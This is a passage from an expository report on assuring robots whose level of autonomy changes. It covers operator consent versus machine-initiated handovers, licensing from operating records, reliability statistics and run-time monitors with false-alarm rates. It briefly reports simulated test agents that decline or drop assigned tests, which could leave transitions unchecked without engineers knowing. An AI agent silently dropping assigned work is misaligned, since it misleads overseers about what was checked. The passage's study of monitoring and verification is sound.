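| Any single change | Invariance | 0.40 s | 0.0018 s | about 230 times |
| Any single change | Response | 0.77 s | 0.093 s | about 8 times |
| Action added to an arrow | Invariance, quick test | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | about 100,000 times |
| Action added to an arrow | Response, general method | 2,871 s | 2,424 s | 1.2 times |
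| Action added to an arrow | Response, quick test | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | about 480 million times |

The last speed-up is the most striking but the least typical. The quick test for response properties never approves a harmful change, but it rejects many harmless ones, and half of its results on these plans were wrong. Gordon argues that this hardly matters, because an agent can try many changes in far less time than one full check takes. That argument holds if another change would work as well, but a robot that needs one particular change may never get it approved. The general method does not reject harmless changes in this way, but its speed-up of 1.2 times was not statistically significant.

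Random plans are also a poor guide to real ones. The method does not cover deadlines or probabilities, and it requires a plan written as states and arrows. A neural network typically learns by adjusting many numbers at once, which does not correspond to adding or deleting an arrow.

### Who checks the checker

When an autonomous system learns or works somewhere new, Leahy and colleagues would like it to determine how far the change has weakened its original verification, and perhaps warn its users that it has become less reliable. Their most ambitious proposal is a system that updates its own verification, for example by running more simulations or tests. They point out that the component doing this would also need to be verified.

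In Gordon's scheme, the checking program stays the same when the plan changes. Engineers could therefore verify the checker once, before deployment, as they would a run-time guard, and would not need an endless series of checkers. They would still have to make sure that learning can't alter the checker or the list of properties, and that the robot can't use a new plan until it has passed the check.

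A robot that re-checks itself by simulation is harder to trust, because the simulator has to match conditions that have just changed. If the plant recoats the pump hall floor, the robot could pass ten thousand simulated drives overnight, but unless someone has measured the new surface, all of them will have used the grip of the old floor.

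## The case for leaving changes of level to people

A robot that learns and re-checks its own plans can still surprise its operator, because the operator takes no part in deciding when the level of autonomy changes. The simplest remedy is to give that decision to a person. Operators who order a change know what it will be and when it will happen, and those who agree to one at least know just before it happens. On this view, the machine may propose a change but should not make it without the operator's approval.

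The inspection robot's operator knew about the rise to level 4 because they had ordered it, but did not learn that the robot had lowered its own level to 2 until a request for approval reached the control room.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, give two reasons for hesitating to let the machine decide. Operators who take pride in their manual skill may refuse to accept a computer's decision about when to use it. And a system that changes unpredictably may add to the workload it was meant to reduce, a danger that Billings and Woods had pointed out in 1994. (Researchers in this field usually write "adaptable" for what other fields call adjustable.)

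The operator gains this predictability, but the designer cannot know in advance when a person will order a change. The designer therefore still has to verify the robot for every order that the rules allow.

### What the operator pays

Miller and Parasuraman (2007) describe a trade-off in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*. For an operator and a machine to achieve more together, either the operator has to do more work or the machine has to do more that the operator can't foresee, unless the designers find a better way to divide the job.

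Suppose one operator supervises twelve inspection robots, and each robot would benefit from ten changes of level in a two-hour shift. If the operator needs a minute to notice, judge and order each change, the 120 changes take the whole shift. If the robots change level by themselves, the operator spends no time on the changes but faces 120 that nobody ordered. The operator could also leave all twelve robots at level 2. That would be predictable, but the robots would spend much of the shift waiting for approval.

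### Calling a play

Delegation is meant to reduce the effort of giving each order. Miller and Parasuraman borrow the idea of a playbook from sports, where a coach can direct eleven players with one word because they have all learned the play it stands for. Similarly, the operator and the machine share a model of the work in which large tasks break down into smaller ones, and the operator can give an order at any level of detail. Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

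For the inspection robot, a play called "check for a leak" might have four steps:

1. Drive to the valve, at level 4 where the hall is empty and at level 2 where it is cluttered.
2. Photograph the valve from two sides at level 4.
3. Measure the radiation, and propose a handover to the operator if it is above normal.
4. Report and wait.

The operator can call this play for valve 12 in a few seconds. Adding "but don't go under the scaffold" takes longer, and going through the planned route before the robot sets off takes longer still, but gives the operator a much better idea of what the robot will do. The operator can decide each time how much effort to put into making the robot predictable. One order also covers several changes of level. The operator may not know exactly when the robot will drop to level 2, but has agreed to the conditions under which it will.

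Delegation also helps settle what the robot should report. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that a machine cannot save people any mental effort if they have to follow everything it is doing and why. After calling a play, the operator mainly needs to hear about departures from it.

Someone has to write the plays, and a robot still has to stop and ask when it meets a situation they don't cover. In 2007, Parasuraman and colleagues called the evidence for delegation preliminary. They did not know whether delegation would still help when the operator was busy and under stress.

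### Choosing step by step at NASA

NASA tried a stricter version in which people set the level of each step before the work begins. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues started from the written procedures that astronauts and flight controllers already follow (*Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*). A person marks each step as manual, automated or "consent", which means the software carries it out only after someone approves. Flight rules and the available sensors limit the choice. If the person refuses consent, the software stops the procedure.

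Each step that either a person or the software can perform contains instructions for both. Engineers can certify both sets of instructions at once, so the crew can later automate more steps without a costly recertification. The crew also knows before the procedure starts who will perform each step.

Schreckenghost and colleagues tried this on a detailed simulation of the International Space Station in which a power switch tripped unexpectedly. They ran the sixteen-step repair procedure once with every step manual and once with eight steps automated. The software followed the procedure correctly both times, and the second run appeared to be faster, although the researchers call that evidence anecdotal. The runs show that the scheme can work, but two are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

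If all sixteen steps allowed all three settings, there would be 3^16, or about 43 million, ways to run the procedure. Certifying each step separately is enough only if the procedure states everything each step needs from the one before. Schreckenghost and colleagues found that written procedures often left out these conditions because crews learned them in training, and had to add them before the software could run the steps.

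### When choosing is itself a burden

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues measured the burden on people of deciding when to change the level of automation. Students tracked a moving target with a joystick while they managed fuel tanks and watched for failures. In one experiment, electrodes on the scalp measured how engaged each student was, and the computer used this measurement to decide when to take over the tracking task or hand it back. In another, students pressed the space bar whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic tracking.

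Students who had to decide on changes of level themselves rated their workload at 73.5 out of 100, compared with 58.6 for those whose brain signals triggered the changes. Performance did not differ significantly. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two groups were in different experiments.

A comparison within the second experiment is more convincing. Each student with a working space bar had a partner who experienced the same switches at the same times but could not control them. The partners rated their workload at 60.5. The students who could choose made 43% more error than their partners in managing the fuel. Since both groups experienced the same switches, the extra burden came from having to decide. Most of the students who could choose used the automation only about 7% of the time.

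These results are evidence against relying on operators to recognize when they need help. They are less relevant to a machine that proposes a change and waits for an answer. The students were not trained pilots, and the ten-second limit may have made the automation hardly worth using.

### Twenty-four Army aviators

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested proposals directly in an experiment with 24 qualified Army aviators, who had flown about 2,600 hours on average. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues dated November 2025, describes the experiment. Each aviator sat at a desktop computer and had to put out warning lights, retune a radio, keep a target centred and balance fuel tanks at the same time. The computer could take over any of the four tasks, but it did them only about as well as a novice.

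The software estimated workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate crossed an upper limit, the computer either took over a task (a forced handover) or lit a switch to suggest that the aviator give it one (a voluntary handover). It returned tasks in the same two ways when the estimate fell too low. The display was either transparent, with an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the limits, or opaque, with only the switches. Each aviator flew for ten minutes with each of the four combinations of handover and display.

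Vogl and colleagues combined many measurements into one score each for workload, situational awareness and trust. The table gives the effect size η², which is roughly the share of the variation that a factor explains after setting aside the other influences. It also gives p, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect.

| Score | Transparent or opaque display | Voluntary or forced handover | Interaction of the two |
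| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload | 0.35 (p = 0.002) | 0.07 (p = 0.205) | 0.29 (p = 0.006) |
| Awareness | 0.29 (p = 0.005) | 0.58 (p < 0.001) | 0.24 (p = 0.012) |
| Trust | 0.11 (p = 0.098) | 0.34 (p = 0.002) | 0.10 (p = 0.131) |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handovers improved awareness and trust. They also expected transparent displays to lower workload, but report that the displays raised it, perhaps because the panel was one more thing to read. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers by default, explanations on request, and forced handovers only in emergencies.

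The averages behind these scores support the conclusion about handovers much better than the one about displays.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Understanding of the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
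| Anticipation of what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

Vogl and colleagues' finding that transparent displays raise workload needs checking before anyone designs a cockpit around it, because their conclusions contradict their averages. They base the finding mainly on multitasking efficiency and the warning lights, and write that transparent displays made both worse, but the averages for both were better with transparent displays. They also describe anticipation as better with opaque displays, though its average was better with transparent ones. The aviators' own ratings of their workload hardly differed between the two types of display.

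Voluntary handovers have a large and consistent benefit for understanding. One question was which tasks the computer had taken over in the previous round, which aviators could obviously answer more easily if they had set the switches themselves. The result is therefore less surprising, but it is just as relevant, because an operator who does not know what the machine is controlling can't predict what it will do. The aviators also did much better on the radio task when handovers were voluntary, but they were slightly worse at reporting the current state of the instruments.

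The evidence on trust is weaker. Questionnaire answers barely changed, and the only individual measure that differed significantly was how long aviators looked at the fuel task while the computer ran it. Vogl and colleagues interpret less looking as more trust, but when the automation performs like a novice, it could equally be a lapse of attention.

The experiment also leaves the central claim partly untested, since Vogl and colleagues do not report whether aviators could predict the computer's next change. Twenty-four people is a small sample for so many measurements, and ten minutes is a short time to learn to trust or distrust a machine. A desktop task has none of the motion or danger of flight. The workload estimate came from a script, so the computer did not have to assess a real pilot's state.

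Still, voluntary handovers did not raise the aviators' workload ratings, whereas choosing freely had raised the students'. One plausible reason is that the aviators only had to answer a suggestion, while the students had to notice for themselves that they needed help.

### People who approve bad proposals

Asking for consent protects the operator only if the operator judges the proposal. Parasuraman and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and others in which people chose which friendly unit should attack the most dangerous enemy. People's accuracy fell sharply when the computer recommended a wrong choice, but not when it gave only the relevant facts. The drop was larger when the computer was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, probably because people had less reason to doubt it.

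For the inspection robot, this suggests that a request to move to level 4 should show the evidence, such as a camera view of the hall and the time since the last person passed through. Putting an "approve" button next to a recommendation encourages the operator to approve it.

### When nobody can consent

An overloaded person may not even read the proposal. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski expect that an overloaded ship's operator would very likely neglect the extra task of switching levels. Their design therefore includes a safety net for threats the crew has missed. If a hostile missile comes within a set distance and nobody has responded, the computer steps in.

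Machine-triggered help can also work well when people are busy. Parasuraman and colleagues cite a study of military air traffic controllers whose workload was lower when a decision aid appeared only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. The study did not test controllers who could call up the aid themselves, so it supports well-timed help more than taking the choice away from people.

Fighter aircraft provide the clearest case for letting a system take control without the pilot's permission. Auto GCAS, the ground-collision system that rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016, acts when a pilot may be disoriented, fixated on a target or unable to respond. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 deaths occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

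Official counts of lives saved vary with their date and with what qualifies as a save. The laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) gives the Air Force Safety Center's total in April 2022 as 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the three F-22 cases as definite, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, but even the lowest count is strong evidence that a rule requiring consent would have killed people.

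Auto GCAS is only a partial exception to the principle. The U.S. Air Force reports that one squadron briefs its pilots on what the system does, so they know the rule for takeovers before they take off. That rule applies only just before a crash. A pilot who flies with the system switched on has in effect agreed to the takeover in advance, much as an operator agrees to the steps of a play.

Parasuraman and colleagues take a similar position. They recommend that new adaptive systems at first either ask permission or announce a change that the operator can veto, but they allow certain safety responses without permission. A veto is weaker protection than permission because silence counts as agreement, as it did under the Electric Elves' five-minute rule.

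The time available can determine which rule a particular change needs. When the inspection robot fails to find a way past the scaffold, it can stand still until the operator answers, so it has no reason to impose a change. But if the robot is moving at 1 m/s on a dry floor and a person is walking toward it, so that the gap closes at 2.5 m/s, it must start braking when the person is 3.25 metres away. If the operator needs four seconds to answer, the robot would have to ask for permission to brake when the person was still 13.25 metres away. That is impossible in a five-metre gallery, so the robot has to brake first and tell the operator afterwards.

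## The case for relying on tests and operating records

The inspection robot's braking distances come from a model, and the proofs about its decisions depend on assumptions. Supporters of testing argue that every model leaves something out and that its makers can't be sure beforehand whether what's missing matters. A robot that has worked for thousands of hours in varied conditions has faced real floors, radios and people. Supporters think trust should rest on that record, and that the robot should gain autonomy in steps as the record grows.

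Good evidence shows that models mislead. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris. Engineers wrote 20 formal requirements for the arm and checked them by proof and with run-time monitors. Some requirements seemed to hold in simulation, but tests on physical hardware exposed gaps. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly wrong an assessment made before operation can be.

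### Licensing a robot like a driver

Tate, Grier and colleagues developed this position for the US military in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation. They propose licensing autonomous systems much as states license drivers. Just as a driving licence covers certain vehicles and purposes, a robot's licence would cover specified missions, surroundings and ways of operating. Each claim in support of the licence needs evidence and an argument connecting that evidence to the claim. The evidence can include proofs, test results and the system's history in similar conditions.

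The main example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. It might first get a licence to fly in light winds over flat ground, then separate licences for stronger winds and for ground with obstacles, but not yet one for both together. A licence for general use would come last.

Tate and colleagues expect the same progression for levels of autonomy, because some levels are easier to assess than others. Success at the easier levels could add to confidence in the harder ones, "and perhaps eventually to adaptive selection of modes at run time". The inspection robot might get a licence for level 2 throughout the plant, then for level 3 in the pump hall, then for level 4 when the hall is empty. It would get permission to choose its own level only after these.

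A record is useful only if somebody can tell good behaviour from bad. Tate and colleagues call the means of doing this a *normative oracle*, which consists of a standard, a way to compare behaviour with it, and a score. An oracle can score behaviour afterwards, which is often easier than deciding what to do. For example, it is easier to see that a robot has got stuck than to choose a path through rough ground. For changes of level, an oracle might count every rise to level 4 with a person within ten metres as a failure.

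When engineers build an oracle into the product as a run-time monitor, they need a new oracle to test the monitor. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787, where a check for misaligned transponder data became part of the routine that corrected the misalignment. Nobody set a standard for the new routine or watched it during testing, so the developers did not know how often it ran or how long it took. The inspection robot's three-failures rule could hide a poor route planner in the same way if testers recorded only whether the robot ended up safely at level 2.

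The robot would need a new licence after every upgrade, and at regular intervals if it learns. The new licence might allow more or less than the old one, or the plant might reset the robot to its original state. Tate and colleagues conclude that testing may never end for learning systems. Their framework is a proposal that has not been tried, and they concede that the research they draw on offers few practical ways to combine licences for separate modules into one for the whole system.

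### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a robot has dangerous failures at a constant rate of r per hour, each independent of the others. The probability that it runs for T hours without one is e^(−rT). To show that the rate is below r, testers run the robot for so long that a robot with rate r would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r.

If no failure occurs in that time, they have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r. The 95% describes how severe the test was, not the probability that the robot is safe.

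Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of operation, or 125 days of continuous running. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours, a common target for the most critical aircraft systems, takes about three billion hours. That would take one robot about 342,000 years, or a thousand robots about 342 years.

Even these figures are optimistic if the hours of operation are similar. A robot that crosses the same clean hall 3,000 times has not had 3,000 independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops cautious estimates for cases where test results may be correlated.

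In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a fatality to show that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so the 3/r rule gives 275 million miles. Strigini (2021) translates this into 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour for 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show that driverless cars are safe enough, at least in terms of deaths and injuries.

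### What driverless cars have shown so far

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published its latest comparison with human drivers in September 2026. By the end of June, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death (about 3, where human drivers would have had about 58).

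The evidence for fewer injuries is strong. The crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require, and Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the analysis. The comparison has flaws, such as being unable to adjust for the time of day, but flaws of that kind are unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

Waymo says it still has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance. Serious crashes are roughly twenty times as common, so the same record allows a much more reliable comparison of them.

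The total also includes every software release since the service began, so no single version has driven 271 million miles. The reduction in injury crashes varies by crash type, from 96% at intersections to 48% for rear-end crashes. The comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow. The cars also keep to roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

The record also provides almost no evidence about changes of level. All the miles were driven at one high level of autonomy, with no driver in the car to take over, although the car can request information from remote staff. Waymo decides in advance whether a new release is safe enough, using a safety case rather than the comparison, and treats the crash record as a check on that process.

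### Twelve transitions

The inspection robot can change directly from any of its four levels to any other, so it has twelve possible transitions. Each transition needs its own evidence. For example, years of good driving at level 4 do not show that the robot hands over the joystick properly when it drops to level 1.

Suppose the plant wants 95% confidence that a particular transition fails less than once in 1,000 times. By the same reasoning as before, it needs about 3,000 of these transitions without a failure. If the transition happens once every 1,000 hours, that takes three million hours, or 342 years for one robot. A hundred robots would need more than three years, and the plant couldn't change the software during that time.

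Testers can stage the transitions instead. At five minutes per trial, testing each of the twelve transitions 3,000 times would take 3,000 hours. But in a staged trial the operator expects the change and the hall is probably tidy. On the shift described earlier, one change came when an alarm had distracted the operator, and another when scaffolding had appeared overnight. Staged trials provide little evidence about such moments unless testers reproduce those conditions.

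A fall in the number of handovers does not by itself show that a system has become safer. A robot may ask for help less often because it has become more capable or because it has become worse at noticing that it is in trouble. Developers of driverless cars count *disengagements*, when control passes from the car to a human driver. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that the trend in disengagements is useful for planning but does not support claims about safety.

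### When the record goes out of date

An operating record describes one version of a system in one set of conditions. Changing only the rule that selects the autonomy level can make the record misleading. Suppose a robot operating at level 4 makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours in empty halls and once in 1,000 hours in cluttered galleries. If the rule allows level 4 only in empty halls, the record will show the lower rate. A new rule that lets the robot spend 10% of its level 4 time in galleries raises the level 4 error rate about elevenfold, even though the driving software is the same.

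*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much an old operating record should count after conditions change, where the usual choice is to keep all of it or none. In its example, a car that has driven in winter conditions moves to summer conditions, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving helps less and less, because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. The paper leaves changes to the software for later work.

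After a failure, engineers who fix the fault can keep the old record or start a new one. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep counting both the failure and the earlier successes, and to assume that the fix changed nothing, even though a new record would give up all those successes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) builds on their result. For the inspection robot, keeping the old record would stop a developer from erasing a bad handover by issuing a new version.

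### Simulated hours

Simulation is the most obvious way to get more hours. If 1,000 computers each ran a simulated robot ten times faster than real time, they would complete three million hours in 12.5 days. Developers already rely heavily on simulation. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million.

Simulated hours are evidence only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. Highways News reported in November 2026, in *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, that the International Organization for Standardization had published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, the first international standard for judging the accuracy of simulators for automated vehicles. Assessors examine how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the result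 to support an application under new United Nations approval rules. The principles are also meant to suit ships and aircraft.

A common standard should make it harder to pass off results from a poor simulator as evidence, though it can't make up for missing measurements. Changes of autonomy level add another problem, because simulating a handover means simulating a person. Tate and colleagues would put real operators into the test environment where possible, which makes the handovers more realistic but prevents the simulation from running faster than the operator.

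### Searching for rare changes

Testers can also search for bugs instead of waiting for them to appear. In an appendix to the licensing proposal by Tate and colleagues, Edmonson and Chaki describe *concolic testing* (from "concrete" and "symbolic"). A tool runs the program on one input and records which way it went at each branch. It then works out an input that would send the program a different way at one of those branches, and runs the program on that input. The method works on large real programs as well as on models, so the bugs it finds are usually real.

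Concolic testing is a general technique, but it suits changes of autonomy level well because a written rule for changing level is a branch in the program. The inspection robot's three-failures rule is one example. If each attempt to plan a route had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, random testing would produce three failures in a row about once in a million sets of three attempts. A concolic tool would detect that the program had never taken the "three failures" branch and construct a map that triggered it.

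Such a search can show that a transition has a fault, but not how often the fault will occur, because the tool deliberately chose rare conditions. To estimate a rate, testers can use *importance splitting*, which the appendix also lists. They divide the path to a rare event into stages, and when a simulated run reaches a new stage, they start many new runs from that point. If an accident needs three stages, each with a 1% chance of following the last, ordinary simulation would produce it about once in a million runs. With splitting, testers can estimate each stage's probability from a few thousand runs and multiply the results.

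In *Test Agents*, Enoiu and Frasheri (2016) suggest giving the tests adaptive autonomy as well. Normally a central program decides which tests to run after each software change. In their design, each test is an agent that decides when to run and whether to request or offer help. Suppose a code change prevents one agent from exercising every branch of a function, so it asks two others for help. One declines because the task does not serve its purpose, and the other covers the missing branches.

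The idea could help when a robot's software changes often, but Enoiu and Frasheri present it as a vision and report no experiments. It would also make the testing itself harder to predict. In simulations by Frasheri and colleagues, agents dropped tasks. If test agents dropped tests in the same way, engineers might believe they had checked a transition that no agent had tested.

### Combining a proof with a record

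A *Bayesian* analysis starts from how confident an assessor is before the test and updates that confidence with the results. It can therefore take account of a proof, which the 3/r rule ignores. It also takes account of doubt about the proof. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a safety analysis that puts the chance of a mishap at one in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in 100, the overall chance is

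0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

or about one in 1,000. Almost all the risk comes from the doubt. Safe operation reduces it quickly, because a system that fails once in 100 missions would probably not survive 500. After 500 missions without a mishap, the overall chance falls to about 7 in a million.

The answer depends on how bad the system is if the analysis is wrong, which the assessor usually does not know. Zhao and colleagues therefore use *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low target ε. The method then finds the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that statement. With a failure-free record, the worst case is that a system that misses the target has a rate right at the limit p that the assessor wants to rule out, because a test has most difficulty exposing a system that is only just too bad.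 After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose a proof and past experience make the plant's engineers 90% confident that the inspection robot's rise to level 4 goes wrong at most once in 100,000 times. They want 95% confidence that it goes wrong less than once in 1,000 times. The chance of 755 rises without a failure is 0.992 if the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and 0.470 if it is 1 in 1,000. Weighting these by the engineers' initial 90% confidence and the remaining 10% gives 0.9 × 0.992 = 0.893 and 0.1 × 0.470 = 0.047. After 755 rises without a failure, their confidence is therefore 0.893/(0.893 + 0.047), or 95%. The table compares other starting points, for a transition that happens once in 1,000 hours.

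| Confidence before the trials | Failure-free transitions needed | Years for one robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 755 | 86 |
| 50% | 2,973 | 339 |
| 10% | 5,191 | 592 |
| Not used (3/r rule) | 2,995 | 342 |

High confidence in a proof cuts the required testing to a quarter, but low confidence raises it above what the ordinary rule requires. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. Showing that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers takes 275 million miles without a fatality if no prior confidence is assumed. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, the requirement falls to 69 million miles, but with 10% confidence it rises to 476 million.

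The 90% confidence in the whole transition is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be free of safety faults. Few systems that choose their own autonomy level have such a history. A proof about the robot's decisions isn't enough by itself, because it doesn't cover the camera.

A single failure can undo the benefit. Under the formula, about 186 million miles with no fatality are enough to show a rate below about 4 fatalities per billion miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with one fatality, the requirement rises to 3.88 billion miles. It rises so much because the formula uses the most pessimistic reading of the assessor's confidence, which is that a car that meets the target is almost perfect. A fatality is then strong evidence that this car does not meet the target.

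Their method also covers a new version of the software. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version must drive about 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it must drive about 170 million, far more than the old version did, because the assessor's 90% confidence applied only to the old version and the assessor believes less strongly that the new one is probably no worse. Small changes to the rule for choosing levels therefore need a convincing argument that they make nothing worse.

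### Granting autonomy in steps

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, apply this kind of reasoning to the practice of starting small. They ask how likely the next period of operation is to pass without a mishap, a more modest question than whether the failure rate is below one in a billion.

Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the robot has no dangerous fault at level 4 and assume nothing about how bad it is otherwise. Let x be the chance that a faulty robot would have survived the record so far. For a next period k times as long as that record, the chance of no mishap is

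(0.9 + 0.1x^(k+1)) / (0.9 + 0.1x),

and the worst case is the value of x that makes this smallest. After 1,000 hours without a mishap, the robot has at least a 97.4% chance of getting through another 1,000 hours, and at least a 94.0% chance of getting through another 5,000.

These figures justify a gradual extension for a robot whose worst mistake is to get stuck. They are much too low for one that could crush a worker, because the chance of an accident in the next 5,000 hours could still be as high as 6%. There is also no level 4 record to support the first 1,000 hours. The plant can have someone watch the robot during that time, but the robot is then working at level 3, and an operator who steps in may prevent a mishap that the record was supposed to reveal.

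## Whether a system can recognise when its level should change

A robot's operating record is evidence only for conditions like those in which it was collected, so something has to detect when the robot leaves them. Run-time guards, self-adjusting systems and handovers on request all rely on the machine to do this. A guard acts only when its monitor reports danger, and a robot that asks for help must first detect that it needs some. If the detection fails, the robot may continue at level 4, without warning, in a place where nobody has shown that it works.

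### Three things to detect

A machine that is leaving its operating envelope might break a requirement, receive unfamiliar input, or rely on a model that no longer fits the world.

A *broken requirement* is the easiest to detect, provided the machine can measure whatever the requirement mentions. Farrell and colleagues report that, in the study of the debris-catching arm, run-time monitors detected faults the researchers had introduced on purpose.

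The limits of an envelope can also serve as requirements. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks that the aircraft's distance and angles are within a defined approach cone. It follows written rules, so engineers could verify the monitor itself. The envelope also requires clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the images had no weather data.

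An *unfamiliar input* differs from a network's training data. *Out-of-distribution detection* looks for such inputs, for example by comparing an image's brightness with the range in the training images. Steam filling a gallery might trigger it. Unfamiliar inputs can also occur inside the envelope because, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out, a system's model only approximates its envelope. However, a network may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on a familiar one, so Dario and colleagues add a separate monitor that looks for signs of error inside the network.

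A *model that no longer fits the world* is the hardest to detect. If the plant recoats the floor of the pump hall overnight and the new surface halves the robot's braking, the camera images still look normal, the hall is mapped and empty, and the robot breaks no requirement until it fails to stop in time. Leahy and colleagues write that neither run-time monitoring nor out-of-distribution detection is meant for this problem. They call for methods to distinguish a system that has left its envelope from one whose model of the envelope is wrong.

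One approach is to compare predictions with results. If a robot's predicted deceleration is 1 m/s² and the measured value is 0.5 m/s², something has changed. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) applies this approach to software that predicts vehicles' paths, tracking the software's errors as the true paths become known.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The robot gets no evidence about the floor until it brakes, and the first time it brakes hard may be when a person is in front of it. A mismatch also doesn't identify its cause, which may be a slippery floor or a faulty wheel-speed sensor.

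### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the inspection robot is outside its envelope for one hour in every 1,000, and a monitor catches 99% of those hours but gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million hours of operation, the robot is outside its envelope for 1,000 hours, and the monitor catches 990 of them. It also gives false alarms in 9,990 of the remaining 999,000 hours. Only 990 of its 10,980 alarms, or about 9%, are true.

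Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects intruders in computer systems. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Erbacher complains that the field still does not clearly understand how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

An operator supervising twelve such robots would get a false alarm about every 8 hours and a true one about every 84. One false alarm per shift is tolerable if each takes a minute to check and the operator keeps checking them.

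With a higher threshold, the monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more exits from the envelope. The table is based on the assumption that the monitor gives every hour a score, and that the scores inside and outside the envelope follow two bell curves of equal width.

| False alarms in hours inside the envelope | Hours outside that the monitor catches | Share of alarms that are true | Hours missed, of 1,000 |
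| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99.0% | 9% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 94.1% | 49% | 59 |
| 0.01% | 82.5% | 89% | 175 |
| 0.001% | 65.1% | 98% | 349 |

To make about nine alarms in ten true, the plant has to accept more than 17 times as many missed hours.

A monitor could collect more evidence before it gives an alarm, but this delays the alarm. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring* treats a short detection delay and a long average time between false alarms as competing goals. If a robot drives at 1 m/s toward a person who is walking toward it at 1.5 m/s, each extra second of delay shortens the gap between them by 2.5 metres.

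An error rate also needs a unit to be meaningful. A monitor that checks ten images a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per image would produce 360 false alarms an hour. Successive images are similar, so many of these alarms would merge into one long alarm, but a rate per image still can't be used as a rate per hour.

### What recent monitors achieve

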